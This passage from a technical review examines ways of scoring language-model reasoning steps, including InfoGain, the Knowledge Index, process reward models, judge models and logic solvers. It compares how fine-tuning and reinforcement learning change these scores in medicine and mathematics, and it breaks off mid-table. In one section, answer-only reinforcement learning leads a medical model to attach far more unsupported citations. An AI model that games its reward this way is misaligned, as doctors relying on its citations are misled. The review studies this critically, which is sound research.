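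InfoGain doesn't need the assumption, because it uses the answer key directly. But the results still matter for choosing a scorer, because a model that tends to become confident in wrong answers as it reads is a poor choice for scoring whether a step helps. The 3B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 had positive correlations on three of the four tests even before SFT, which is mildly encouraging for the 7B version that Wu and colleagues use. However, none of the four tests covers medicine.

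### A clear signal in mathematics but not in medicine

*EvalQReason* (Freja, Catak and colleagues, 2026) compares mathematics with medicine, using a measure that needs no answer key for individual steps. For each step, it averages the model's next-token probabilities over the whole vocabulary. It then calculates how much this average shifts from one step to the next, and how far each step is from the final step. A large shift between neighboring steps might mean that the model's reasoning has become disconnected. Like measures of progress toward the correct answer, this method tests whether probabilities alone can show if reasoning is going well, but it doesn't measure that progress.

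The study used three models with 7 billion parameters each. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, correct solutions generally had smaller and steadier shifts. Classifiers that used summaries of the shifts to predict whether the final answer was correct had an AUC between 0.74 and 0.82. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random correct trace above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Neural networks given the whole sequence of shifts did better, with an F1 of up to 0.88. On the harder AIME problems, results for the simple classifiers varied widely, from 0.40 to 0.82. Qwen2.5 solved only 33 of those problems, so its scores there are based on few correct answers.

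On MedQA, the correct and incorrect traces looked almost the same. The simple classifiers had an AUC between 0.56 and 0.67. The neural networks had an F1 between 0.63 and 0.70, but a classifier that called every answer correct would get about 0.60 to 0.65, because the models answered 43% to 48% of the questions correctly.

The relation between length and accuracy also differed between the two fields. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B was right in 59.8% of its short traces and 31.1% of its long ones, probably in large part because hard problems take more steps. A score that falls with length, like InfoGain, will therefore tend to agree with correctness in mathematics. On MedQA, the same model was right in 51.1% of its short traces, 45.6% of the medium ones and 58.2% of the long ones, so there is no such reason to divide by the number of steps there.

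Freja and colleagues suggest that diagnosis relies on processes that these probabilities reflect less well. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, which is that the medical traces were short, often three to five steps, and gave the classifier little information. The errors may also differ in kind. A mistake in algebra can produce inconsistent expressions, and the model's predictions may become unstable as it continues. But a model that has learned a false fact about carboplatin can state it as fluently as a true one, and the next step may look normal.

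## Whether a step follows from the steps before it

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* presents InfoGain as a measure of how well a model reasons, with higher values reflecting "stronger reasoning capabilities". Ton and colleagues state the assumption behind such measures openly, which is that each correct step should provide information that helps to predict the correct answer. Written out, the argument is:

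1. Good reasoning makes the correct answer more probable.
2. This step made the correct answer more probable.
3. So this step is good reasoning.

This inference has the same form as the argument that John Paul II must be a pope because he lives in the Vatican, and it is invalid for the same reason. The conclusion doesn't follow because bad reasoning can also make the correct answer more probable. Suppose a pupil has to simplify 16/64, strikes out the 6 in both numbers, and gets 1/4. The answer is right, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. A scorer model that reads the pupil's step will still give 1/4 a much higher probability than before.

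The first premise also fails for single steps. Rewriting 16/64 as 32/128 is valid but gets no closer to the answer. In the bladder cancer question, the sound observation that cisplatin produces free radicals can even make the correct answer less likely for a while.

A weaker version of the argument still holds, in which a gain is only evidence that a step is good. On PRM800K, where the method of Ton and colleagues flagged 84% of the wrong steps and 37% of the correct ones, a step that wasn't flagged had about an 80% chance of being correct. But half the steps in that test were wrong. If only one in ten had been, about 80% of the flagged steps would have been correct. The gain is useful evidence in that test, but it isn't reliable enough to establish that a particular step is wrong.

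### Three properties and their combinations

A step can therefore have any combination of truth, validity and informativeness. The steps in this table are made-up examples about the bladder cancer question. "True" refers to the step's conclusion, and the "Brings D closer?" column is a guess about how a typical scorer would respond.

| Step | True? | Follows? | Brings D closer? |
|---|---|---|---|
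| He received cisplatin, which cross-links DNA, so his drug cross-links DNA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He is 67, so he is over 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthracyclines work through free radicals, so option C is wrong | Yes | No | Yes |
| He is 67, so he received his drug through a vein | Yes | No | No |
| Carboplatin damages hearing more often than cisplatin, so he probably received carboplatin | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
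| Chemotherapy always comes as tablets, so he swallowed his | No | Yes | No |
| He is a man, so he received carboplatin | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Free radicals damaged his ear, so they are the main way the drug treats his cancer | No | No | No |

The step about anthracyclines is the one that both the Knowledge Index and InfoGain would miss, and it is close to what GPT-4o wrote.

Whether an error is a false claim or a bad inference can depend on which premises are stated. If the pupil adds that striking out a shared digit never changes a fraction, the inference becomes valid, but the added premise is false. Anyone can repair an invalid step this way, so a grader has to judge the reasons stated in the step.

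Mathematics makes this especially important. That 16/64 equals 1/4 is provable, so a grader who asks only whether the result can be derived somehow will pass the pupil's step. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026), which checks derivations written by people, avoids this by using only the support that the writer cites. If $c_i$ is the conclusion of step $i$ in formal logic, and $S_i$ is the set of premises and earlier steps cited for it, the step passes when

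$$S_i \models c_i$$

which means that the inference from $S_i$ to $c_i$ is deductively valid. A derivation can then establish its final target while some of its steps fail.

*What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such combinations in real solutions. Six experts in mathematics education labeled steps for relevance (whether a step addresses a necessary part of the problem) and coherence (whether it follows logically from the steps before it, which is close to validity here). The steps already had correctness labels. Among grade-school solutions with at least one wrong step, 52% still reached the right answer if every step was relevant and coherent, compared with 24% if any step failed either test. These percentages come from only about 50 flawed solutions, but they suggest that a wrong step is less likely to lead to a wrong answer when every step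 is relevant and coherent.

### Scoring validity and informativeness separately

*RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023), published two years before InfoGain, scores a trace for both "correctness" and "informativeness". Its correctness score is close to a measure of validity, because it compares a step with the question and the rest of the trace without using an outside source.

ReCEval treats each sentence as a step and splits it into claims, one of which is the conclusion and the others premises. In "cisplatin is a platinum drug and platinum drugs cross-link DNA, so cisplatin cross-links DNA", the last claim is the conclusion. The method then makes three measurements:

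- **Within the step.** A model trained to judge whether one text implies another estimates the probability that the premises imply the conclusion. A conclusion that is merely compatible with the premises gets a low score.
- **Against earlier text.** The same kind of model looks for contradictions between the conclusion $c_i$ and each statement $r$ in the question or among the earlier conclusions. The score is $1 - \max_r P_{\text{contradiction}}(r, c_i)$.
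- **Information gain.** A language model measures how much the step raises the log probability of the answer that the trace reaches.

On each measure, the trace gets the score of its worst step.

The comparison with earlier text is much more lenient than the one within a step, since it passes any claim the earlier text doesn't contradict. The false claim about carboplatin in the lucky trace would probably pass, because the question doesn't mention either drug. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit inferences that rely on a lot of unstated knowledge, which is a serious limitation for medicine.

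To test the scores, they took multi-step science proofs from the Entailment Bank collection and inserted one error at a time. The figures below are values of Somers' D, a correlation that is 1 when a score perfectly separates faulty traces from good ones and 0 when it doesn't separate them at all. ROSCOE is the older set of measures that Wu and colleagues also compared with their own.

| Inserted error | ReCEval score | ReCEval | Best ROSCOE result |
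|---|---|---|---|
| Invented claim | Correctness | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Negated claim | Correctness | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Swapped claim | Correctness | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Word-for-word repetition | Informativeness | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Paraphrase of an earlier step | Informativeness | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Irrelevant sentence | Informativeness | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The two scores seem to catch separate kinds of error partly because the comparison pairs each error with the score designed for it. Prasad and colleagues also ran both scores on errors that people had marked in real model output. The models were answering GSM8K problems and questions about a paragraph of text (DROP).

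| Marked error | GSM8K, correctness | GSM8K, informativeness | DROP, correctness | DROP, informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty deduction | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Invented claim | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Irrelevant or redundant text | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| Repetition | 0.63 | 0.87 | −0.12 | 0.89 |

Informativeness is still better at detecting padding. But the two scores are nearly equal at detecting invented claims and faulty deductions, perhaps because a real trace can contain several errors at once. Both are poor at detecting faulty deductions, which are the most important errors for a test of validity to catch.

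Part of the weakness comes from errors the program makes when it divides the text into premises and conclusions. When the researchers used the correct ones from the original proofs instead, the within-step score for swapped claims rose from 0.37 to 0.54.

The same experiments provide evidence that a good step does not always raise the probability of the answer. Only 72.7% of the human-written proofs had a positive gain at every step. When the researchers added up the gains over each run of three consecutive steps, 92.0% of the proofs had only positive totals. A step in a good proof may therefore contribute nothing measurable until a later step uses it.

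### Whether a good fact-checker is also a good logic-checker

If the criteria are separate, a grader built for one may be poor at another. Lee and Hockenmaier checked for this in three existing tests, using their four criteria of groundedness, validity, coherence and utility.

Groundedness and validity were only weakly related. In REVEAL, the model that was best at comparing steps with sources did far worse on logic than the general-purpose models. Validity was closely related to coherence in PRMBench, a test with deliberately altered mathematics steps. Graders that were good at spotting contradictions between steps were also good at spotting missing premises, though this may partly reflect general ability, since a stronger model tends to do better on any two tests.

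The survey compares graders trained from the same base model. Those trained on utility, a step's chance of leading to the right answer, were significantly worse at finding invalid steps than those trained on human or model judgments of validity. Training only on examples where the utility and validity labels agreed produced a strong grader, so the two kinds of information seem to complement each other.

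### Process reward models

The graders in that last comparison are process reward models. Such a model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number for each step. Developers use the numbers to choose among several solutions or as rewards in RL. The training labels determine what the numbers mean. PRM800K uses human labels of each step's correctness. Math-Shepherd labels each step with the share of sampled continuations from it that succeed. That share measures utility, although people often describe the resulting model as a measure of correctness. *StepWiser* also tries labels based on the change in this success rate, so a step that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as a setback even though most continuations still succeed.

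*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) identifies a different problem in conventional training, which classifies each step without modeling how its status depends on the step before. That omission is awkward in a test of validity, because validity is a relation between steps.

Sampling continuations is also expensive. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, replace it with a kind of information gain. Let $q$ be the question, $s_i$ the step, $A$ the correct answer, and $\tilde{A}_1, \ldots, \tilde{A}_M$ plausible wrong answers. The label is

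$$r_i = \log\frac{p(A \mid q, s_i)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}$$

The first term rewards a step for making the correct answer more likely, and the second penalizes it for making wrong answers more likely. Suppose a step raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 4% and the probability of each wrong answer from 1% to 16%. The correct answer gains 2 bits and each wrong answer gains 4, so the label is −2.

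The researchers trained graders on each term alone and on both together. They then measured how well the graders ranked correct steps above incorrect ones (AUC) and how often a grader picked a correct solution from eight attempts at problems from MATH-500:

| Training label | AUC for steps | Correct solutions picked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 0.419 | 41.6% |
| Wrong answers only | 0.725 | 40.8% |
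| Both | 0.765 | 50.4% |

The grader trained only on gains for the correct answer was worse than chance at ranking steps. A control version, trained with random labels for every step after the first, scored 0.379, so the gains were little better than noise as training labels. The low scores may partly reflect the test, which counts every step after the first error as wrong and so lowers the score of any grader that favors late steps. The result also doesn't apply directly to InfoGain, because the formula here gives the model a step without the steps before it. Still, it is a reason not to treat a rise in the correct answer's probability as a sign that a step is correct.

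The last column of the table shows that the grader that was worse than chance at ranking steps picked slightly more correct solutions than the one with an AUC of 0.725. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review, makes the general point that telling right answers from wrong ones and finding faulty steps are different abilities, and it recommends reporting a score for each. Improved final-answer accuracy therefore doesn't show that a process reward model can recognize a valid step.

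### Asking a judge model

The simplest way to check validity is to ask a language model whether a step follows, but the wording of the question matters. *C2-Faith* (2026), a test of judge models on mathematics, asks the judge whether a step is a direct logical consequence of the previous steps, whether the context contains everything needed to derive it, and whether the reasoning is "sound and mathematically valid". This combines validity with coherence, and possibly with truth, so a judge could reasonably accept or reject a correct inference from an earlier mistake.

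*SAFE* (2026), a verifier for questions that need several documents (unrelated to the 2024 fact-checker of the same name), applies the tests separately. It first checks whether the step is useful. If so, it checks a factual step against the passage and a logical step for a valid calculation, comparison or inference. The drawback of this order is that it never tests the logic of a step that is both useless and invalid.

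A judge's accuracy may also depend on how much of the trace it sees. Do and colleagues suspected that hindsight would bias a judge that reads the whole trace, so they showed it only the question and the steps up to the one under review. On the grade-school problems, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at judging correctness from 63.2% to 89.7%. But accuracy at judging coherence changed by less than two percentage points for each of the seven judges. With the restricted view, GPT-4o reached 90.3% accuracy on coherence, but its macro-F1 was only 0.77, so it did less well on the rarer label.

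Training can improve on a plain prompt. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a judge into a process reward model without step labels. On the four parts of ProcessBench, the trained model's F1 for locating the first error ranged from 39.8 to 58.3, compared with 26.6 to 49.8 for the same base model used as a judge.

Judges also seem to find human errors harder to grade than machine errors. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared mistakes in students' work with mistakes by language models. Students' errors were less predictable to a language model, averaging 0.11 on a measure of predictability, compared with 0.33 for models' errors. The study suggests that this difference contributes to misgrading. A judge's record on model-written traces may therefore overstate how well it would check a doctor's notes.

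### Proof assistants and logic solvers

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms and results already proved, so no one has to judge whether a step is valid.

But Lean checks the formal proof, not the prose trace. A person or model has to translate the prose, and the translation may fill a gap or replace a bad argument with a good one. A formal proof that 16/64 equals 1/4 would not test whether striking out the sixes is valid. Lee and Hockenmaier wrote in their 2025 survey that they knew of no attempt to grade reasoning traces on mathematics problems formalized in Lean.

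*LogicTrack* (2026) follows the model's prose more closely by translating it one step at a time, while the model is still reasoning. Each step has to state its context, an explanation and a new conclusion, so that the conclusion should follow from the other two by logic alone. A second model translates these parts into a formal language, and a solver adds the opposite of the conclusion to the premises. If the result is contradictory, the step is valid. For the argument about popes, the solver would add that John Paul II is not a pope. It would find no contradiction, because people who aren't popes can live in the Vatican too, so the step would fail.

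If the premises already contradict each other, every conclusion passes under this method, because adding any statement to them still gives a contradiction. *LogicTrack* records such contradictions as a separate signal. The method also doesn't establish that the premises are true, so a step can be valid even if it uses the false premise that carboplatin damages hearing more often than cisplatin.

This approach suits medicine poorly. "He probably received cisplatin" doesn't strictly follow from the patient's symptoms, so a solver would reject it. Adding the premise that every patient with those symptoms received cisplatin would make the step pass, but the premise is false. A formal checker for medicine would have to handle probabilities, and someone would have to supply them.

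### Is validity worth the cost?

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that validity is the property that most directly supports a claim about reasoning ability. They note that most problems allow many routes to the answer, and that grading by answers can't distinguish a model that reliably builds correct steps from one that exploits shortcuts. Validity matters even more when people use the steps themselves, for teaching or debugging, or when a model acts on them with software tools, because one bad step can then do damage even if the final answer is right.

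They use "validity" more broadly than this report does, requiring steps to be correct under the rules of the field and consistent with each other and with the conclusion. They want mechanical checks wherever possible, such as redoing the arithmetic, checking a formal proof or replaying a model's tool use. Where no such check exists, they accept a judge with a rubric but say researchers should treat its verdicts as weaker evidence.

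Defenders of information gain reply mainly that it saves money and time. Human labels for steps are expensive, and experts in medicine are scarcer than people who can check algebra. Information gain needs only an answer key. Lee and colleagues report that their method took 84% less time than sampling continuations and generated 98% fewer tokens, while the resulting grader was slightly better at ranking steps. Some labeling errors may be acceptable when tens of thousands of training solutions need labels.

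That is a good argument for using informativeness as an easily computed substitute during training, at least in mathematics, where people have checked it against human labels. It is a much weaker argument for calling the result a measure of reasoning, especially in medicine. Adding a validity score to the two medical scores that Wu and colleagues use would take little extra work, because GPT-4o already reads every step to check its facts and could also assess whether each inferential step follows if everything before it is true. Doctors would need to grade a sample of the same steps, because REVEAL's general-purpose judges tended to accept bad logic.

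## How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the two scores

Wu and colleagues used the Knowledge Index (KI) and InfoGain to study how training affects a model's reasoning. They worked with two models of about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B (a general-purpose model from 2024) and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

The study compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, reinforcement learning (RL) alone, and SFT followed by RL. Only the SFT data included written explanations. The tests were five sets of medical questions, including MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the expert-level MedXpertQA, and five sets of mathematics problems.

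These are the medical averages for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | KI | InfoGain compared with no training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.71 | – |
| RL alone | 60.24 | Higher |
| SFT alone | 63.40 | About 37% lower |
| SFT, then RL | 64.23 | Similar to SFT alone |

SFT and RL both raised final-answer accuracy in medicine and mathematics. SFT did better in medicine, and RL did better in mathematics. InfoGain fell after SFT in both fields and rose after RL. Wu and colleagues conclude that SFT raises accuracy but lowers reasoning quality, and that it is still necessary in medicine because it supplies the medical knowledge.

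The KI column only partly supports the claim about knowledge. RL alone raised the KI by 10.53 points, about 77% of the gain from SFT, although the RL training included no explanations. The remaining gap of 3.16 points is small enough that it could come from the judge, if GPT-4o accepts slightly more false steps from a model that has learned to write like an expert.

### The model that had learned from R1

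The distilled model did worse than Qwen2.5-7B on the medical tests, both after SFT alone and after SFT followed by RL. Wu and colleagues infer that the general reasoning ability it gained from R1 doesn't transfer well to medicine.

Another explanation is that the distilled model started with less medical knowledge. Wu and colleagues describe the two models as sharing a backbone, but DeepSeek's model card lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialized in mathematics, as the starting point for its 7B distilled model. Hwang and colleagues found weak knowledge scores for the same model, which fits this explanation. A cleaner test would be to train Qwen2.5-7B itself on R1's traces and then give it the medical training.

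The distilled model also shows most clearly that a score can rise while accuracy falls. RL alone raised its InfoGain, but its accuracy on the medical tests fell from 38.07% to 31.48%. This can happen because InfoGain is an average per step. For example, a trace that lowers the scorer's perplexity from 8 to 2 in six steps has an InfoGain of 1. If training shortens the trace to two steps that lower the perplexity only from 8 to 4, InfoGain doubles to 2, even though the scorer ends up giving the correct answer a lower probability.

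RL doesn't always raise the KI either. It improved the accuracy of the facts in Qwen2.5-7B's traces. But according to the project page for *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, adding RL after SFT lowered the distilled model's KI by about two points, even though it slightly improved the model's general performance.

### Figures that don't match

Several figures in the text of *Knowledge or Reasoning?* disagree with its main table:

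| Quantity | Text | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in InfoGain after SFT | 38.9% | 37.1% |
| Gain in KI from SFT | 6.2 | 13.69 |
| Gain in KI from adding RL to SFT | 2.2 | 0.83 |
| InfoGain after SFT | 0.22 | 2.347 |
| Accuracy of one trained model | 54.06 | 60.02 |

Some of these have a likely explanation. The text also gives 6.2 as a gain in accuracy, so calling it a gain in KI is probably a mistake. The 2.2 is correct for four of the five medical tests, but leaves out PubMedQA, where adding RL lowered the KI by 4.7 points. The 0.22 is the average InfoGain over MedQA, PubMedQA and MedXpertQA.

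None of these discrepancies changes the direction of a result, but one affects how to read the InfoGain result. MedMCQA contributes most of the average InfoGain of 2.347, and one other test scores about 1.8. Together they account for about 94% of the average. SFT could therefore have raised or lowered InfoGain on the other three tests without changing the average much.

In December 2025, the project page still cited the original June preprint and repeated the 38.9% figure.

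### Correlations from four models

Wu and colleagues also report that, across the medical tests, accuracy has a correlation of 0.998 with the KI and about 0.70 with InfoGain. That looks like strong evidence that accuracy in medicine depends more on knowledge than on reasoning.

But average scores for just four model variants reproduce both correlations (and only with the accuracy of 54.06 from the text; the table's 60.02 gives 0.987 and 0.705). The usual confidence interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ observations uses

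$$z = \operatorname{artanh}(r) \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With $n = 4$, the standard error of $z$ is 1. For InfoGain, $z$ is about 0.86, with a 95% interval from −1.10 to 2.82. This corresponds to a correlation between −0.80 and 0.99, so the data hardly constrain it. The correlation interval for the KI is much narrower, from 0.90 to just under 1. Both intervals assume that the models are independent, but variants that share a starting model and training data are not independent.

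In results from Hwang and colleagues, adding one model greatly weakens the correlation between knowledge precision and accuracy. The correlation is 0.96 across five of the smaller models they tested (two Llamas, two Phis and a Mistral). It falls to 0.52 when the distilled 7B model, whose precision works out at about 86%, is added. That model is slightly more accurate than Llama3-8B, but its precision is about six points lower. A KI correlation based on four models could be just as sensitive to a single model.

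### Worse reasoning or longer reasoning

The fall in InfoGain after SFT is the main evidence that SFT harms reasoning. But average InfoGain also falls when a trace gets longer. If the total fall in perplexity stayed the same, going from 10 steps to 16 would reduce average InfoGain by 37.5%, about as much as it fell in the experiment.

SFT can lengthen responses far more than that. *X-Reasoner* (2025) compares the same training methods on MedQA data:

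| Training | MedQA accuracy | Accuracy on other health questions | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 47.8% | 111 |
| RL | 57.8% | 53.6% | 103 |
| SFT | 61.9% | 54.2% | 950 |
| SFT, then RL | 64.9% | 55.8% | 1,039 |

The accuracies fit Wu and colleagues' finding that SFT helps more than RL in medicine, and the word counts fit their InfoGain results equally well. SFT made responses almost nine times as long, while RL barely changed their length. If the number of steps had grown by the same factor and the total fall in perplexity had stayed the same, SFT would have cut InfoGain by 88%.

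Length may not account for the whole drop that Wu and colleagues found, because the two experiments used different SFT data and a response with nine times as many words doesn't necessarily have nine times as many steps. But length could easily account for most of the drop, and the SFT model's traces may even have brought the scorer closer to the answer in total. Multiplying each trace's InfoGain by its number of steps would give that total and show whether they did.

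A long trace takes more time and money to produce and gives a reader more to check. The InfoGain result therefore supports saying that SFT makes reasoning less efficient, but not that it makes reasoning worse.

How much knowledge SFT adds is also uncertain. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether SFT teaches reasoning or mainly how to imitate its form. It cites one experiment in which just ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved performance, and other work in which trained models combined simple skills to solve new problems. Because adding true but unnecessary statements raises the KI, a model that only learned to state textbook facts more often would score higher without knowing any more.

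### Dropping false facts or recalling true ones

RL that rewards only answers raised KI by an average of 10.53 points, even though it gives the model no new facts. Wu and colleagues suggest that RL prunes the model's reasoning by teaching it to avoid paths with false or irrelevant facts, which lead to wrong answers more often. They illustrate this with a case of hearing loss after chemotherapy, but a single case can't show that pruning caused the overall gain.

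Better recall could raise the KI without pruning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL helps models retrieve facts they already store. They asked short factual questions, told the models to answer without reasoning, and rewarded correct answers. They also removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training data.

On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, SFT raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 21.4% to 23.7%, and RL raised it to 34.1%. RL also raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 34.6% to 49.6%. The models wrote no reasoning traces, so RL had no reasoning paths to prune.

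The researchers also sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among the questions a model initially got wrong, RL corrected about 52% of those where the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 samples, and 6% to 13% of those where it had never appeared. Before RL, the models could usually find the answers that RL later made reliable if they were given 256 attempts per question. RL therefore seems mostly to have made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce.

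Counting the true and false steps before and after RL would show whether the KI rose through pruning, better recall, or both. Suppose a model's responses contain 30 factual steps, half of them true. Pruning could raise the KI to 60% by removing five false steps, which leaves 15 true steps out of 25. Better recall could also raise it to 60% by turning three false steps into true ones, which gives 18 out of 30.

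The closest study to a replication in another model family doesn't settle this. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and split the test questions, not the reasoning steps, into those that mostly need knowledge and those that mostly need reasoning. SFT on hard reasoning examples raised accuracy on the reasoning questions from 47.1% to 49.1%, while RL raised accuracy on both types. The paper suggests that RL "likely" prunes bad reasoning paths, but this is again a conjecture. The published version, *Reasoning or Knowledge* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reports that SFT followed by RL improves accuracy on both types. James Zou co-wrote both this study and *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, so the two aren't fully independent.

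### Better answers with worse support

In other experiments, RL did not consistently improve the factual accuracy of a trace. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one study in which SFT followed by RL reduced false statements, while either method alone tended to increase them. In another, however, RL often increased them even after SFT.

One of the clearest results comes from Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to search clinical guidelines, a medical database and research abstracts, then write a list of claims with citations and give an answer. After SFT, they continued with RL in two versions. One rewarded only correct answers. The other also required every claim to have support in the documents it cited:

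| Training | Accuracy | Unsupported claims | Overlap with doctors' list of key evidence (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| SFT, then RL on answers | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| SFT, then RL on answers and support | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

Rewarding only the answer nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. The pattern also appeared in a 14-billion-parameter model.

A claim counts as "unsupported" here if it has no citation or its citation doesn't back it up, so it may still be true. A model that recalls a correct fact from memory but attaches the wrong document would get a good KI and a bad score on this measure. That seems to be part of what happened, because when Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant text, accuracy fell by 17 points for the model trained on support but by only 5 for the one trained on answers alone, which evidently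 relied more on memory. This would fit with RL improving recall. Attaching the wrong document is still a serious fault in a medical tool, because a doctor who follows the citation won't find the evidence.

Their remedy uses a gate. Leaving out two smaller terms, for the quality and number of searches, the reward is

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + 0.5\, r_{\text{faith}}$$

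where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A small language model estimates how well each claim's citations support it. If every claim passes a threshold, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average level of support. If even one fails, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is −0.5, and the correct answer earns nothing.

A bonus for support isn't enough without the gate. Removing the gate but keeping the bonus raised unsupported claims from 4.7% to 12.8%. The full reward also improved the safety of the model's advice in open-ended consultations, by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale compared with RL on answers alone. A separate judge, GPT-5.5, did the final scoring, so the model had not simply learned to satisfy the checker used in training.

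### Rewards for individual steps

The gate applies to a whole response at once. Rewarding individual steps is more precise. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) traces this line of work to methods such as FSPO, which adds a reward for the factual accuracy of each step, and RLFH, which splits a response into atomic statements and rewards the true ones. Both resemble using a version of the KI as a training signal.

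*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) compared rewards for whole responses with rewards for individual steps. Clinicians helped write a checklist, based on the principles of evidence-based medicine, that covers whether the model asks a clear question, finds relevant evidence, appraises it, applies it to the patient, and reviews its conclusion. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored each step on the relevant items. The training algorithm then compared the step with others the model had written in a similar situation. For example, it compared a search with other searches made when the model had gathered similar evidence.

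These are the average accuracies on seven medical tests for two Qwen3 models that could search for documents:

| Rewards in RL | 1.7B, no SFT | 1.7B, after SFT | 4B, no SFT | 4B, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 38.6% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| Answers only | 41.0% | 46.0% | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Answers and whole responses | 41.5% | 43.8% | 56.8% | 57.1% |
| Answers and individual steps | 47.8% | 47.1% | 61.2% | 59.5% |

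Without SFT, rewarding individual steps added 6.8 and 4.7 percentage points over rewarding answers alone. Applying the process score to the whole response added almost nothing, so the benefit came from assigning credit to the right steps.

After SFT, rewarding steps added only 1.1 and 2.1 points, and both models ended up less accurate than without SFT. This complicates the view that SFT is essential in medicine. However, the SFT here used only 2,650 questions, with traces from DeepSeek-R1, and the models could look facts up, so they had less need to learn them. The survey of SFT mentioned above similarly concludes that, for reasoning models in general, whether SFT helps before RL depends on the conditions.

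*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) uses SFT to teach a model single medical facts and RL to teach it to connect them. The rewards come from paths through a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts. The trained model could answer questions that required chains of four or five facts, although its training included no such questions.

Step rewards can also make traces much shorter. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) penalizes steps that its checker identifies as hallucinated. With this training, Qwen3-1.7B generated about one-eighth as many tokens as with ordinary RL. Comparing the two versions' average InfoGain would therefore have the same length problem, this time favoring the step-trained model.

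### Rewarding progress toward a diagnosis

A training method can also reward progress, much as InfoGain tries to measure it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intern-Med*, give each question a checklist of the intermediate conclusions that a sound solution should reach. A judge model reads the response step by step and records which conclusions it has correctly established. If step $t$ establishes $\Delta_t$ new ones, its weight is

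$$w_t = 1 + \alpha \Delta_t$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. After normalizing the weights, the algorithm multiplies them by the reward for the whole response, which depends on whether the final answer is correct. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the step that identifies cisplatin in the bladder cancer question would have a weight of 1.5, while the remark about the vein would have a weight of 1. Unlike InfoGain, this method doesn't depend on a scorer's probabilities, and splitting a step in two doesn't change the total progress.

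When the answer is wrong, this rule penalizes steps that make progress more than steps that don't, because the reward for the whole response is usually negative. For example, GPT-4o's wrong answer to the bladder cancer question correctly identified cisplatin and then confused the drug's benefit with its side effect. The rule would penalize identifying cisplatin more than the mistake that followed. Correct responses have the opposite effect, so the net effect on that step depends on how often it appears in successful attempts.

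The finished model averaged 84.1% on six medical tests, compared with 71.3% for the model it started from. On responses more than 2.5 times a model's average length, accuracy was 59% for the trained model and 18% for the original. But the training also included a large new collection of medical data, supervised fine-tuning, and distillation from three specialist models. Without a version that has everything except the step weights, we can't tell how much the weights contributed.

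### Training on steps checked in advance

Developers can also check steps before training and use the ones that pass as examples for SFT. *MERLIN-DDx* (Frick, Fast and colleagues, 2026) did this with 10,400 hospital admissions. In its pipeline, a model extracts the patient's symptoms from the admission note, ranks the possible diagnoses, revises the ranking after receiving laboratory results, and predicts the diagnosis codes recorded at discharge.

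Each stage has its own test. The pipeline compares the symptoms and the list of diagnoses with WikiDoc, an online medical encyclopedia, and compares the codes with the hospital's records. The ranking after laboratory results passes only if the confirmed diagnosis comes first. The model writes 30 candidates for a stage and keeps the best one. If that candidate doesn't pass, the model tries again, for up to four rounds. If every round fails, the training example contains the correct answer without reasoning.

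The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 models of four sizes. They also trained a control version of each on the same cases and correct answers but without reasoning traces, so comparing the two versions shows what the traces add. The main measure was macro-F1 for the discharge codes. Micro-F1 gives more weight to common diagnoses than macro-F1 does.

| Model | Macro-F1, no training | Macro-F1, answers only | Macro-F1, with traces | Micro-F1, answers only | Micro-F1, with traces |
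|---|---|---|---|---|---|
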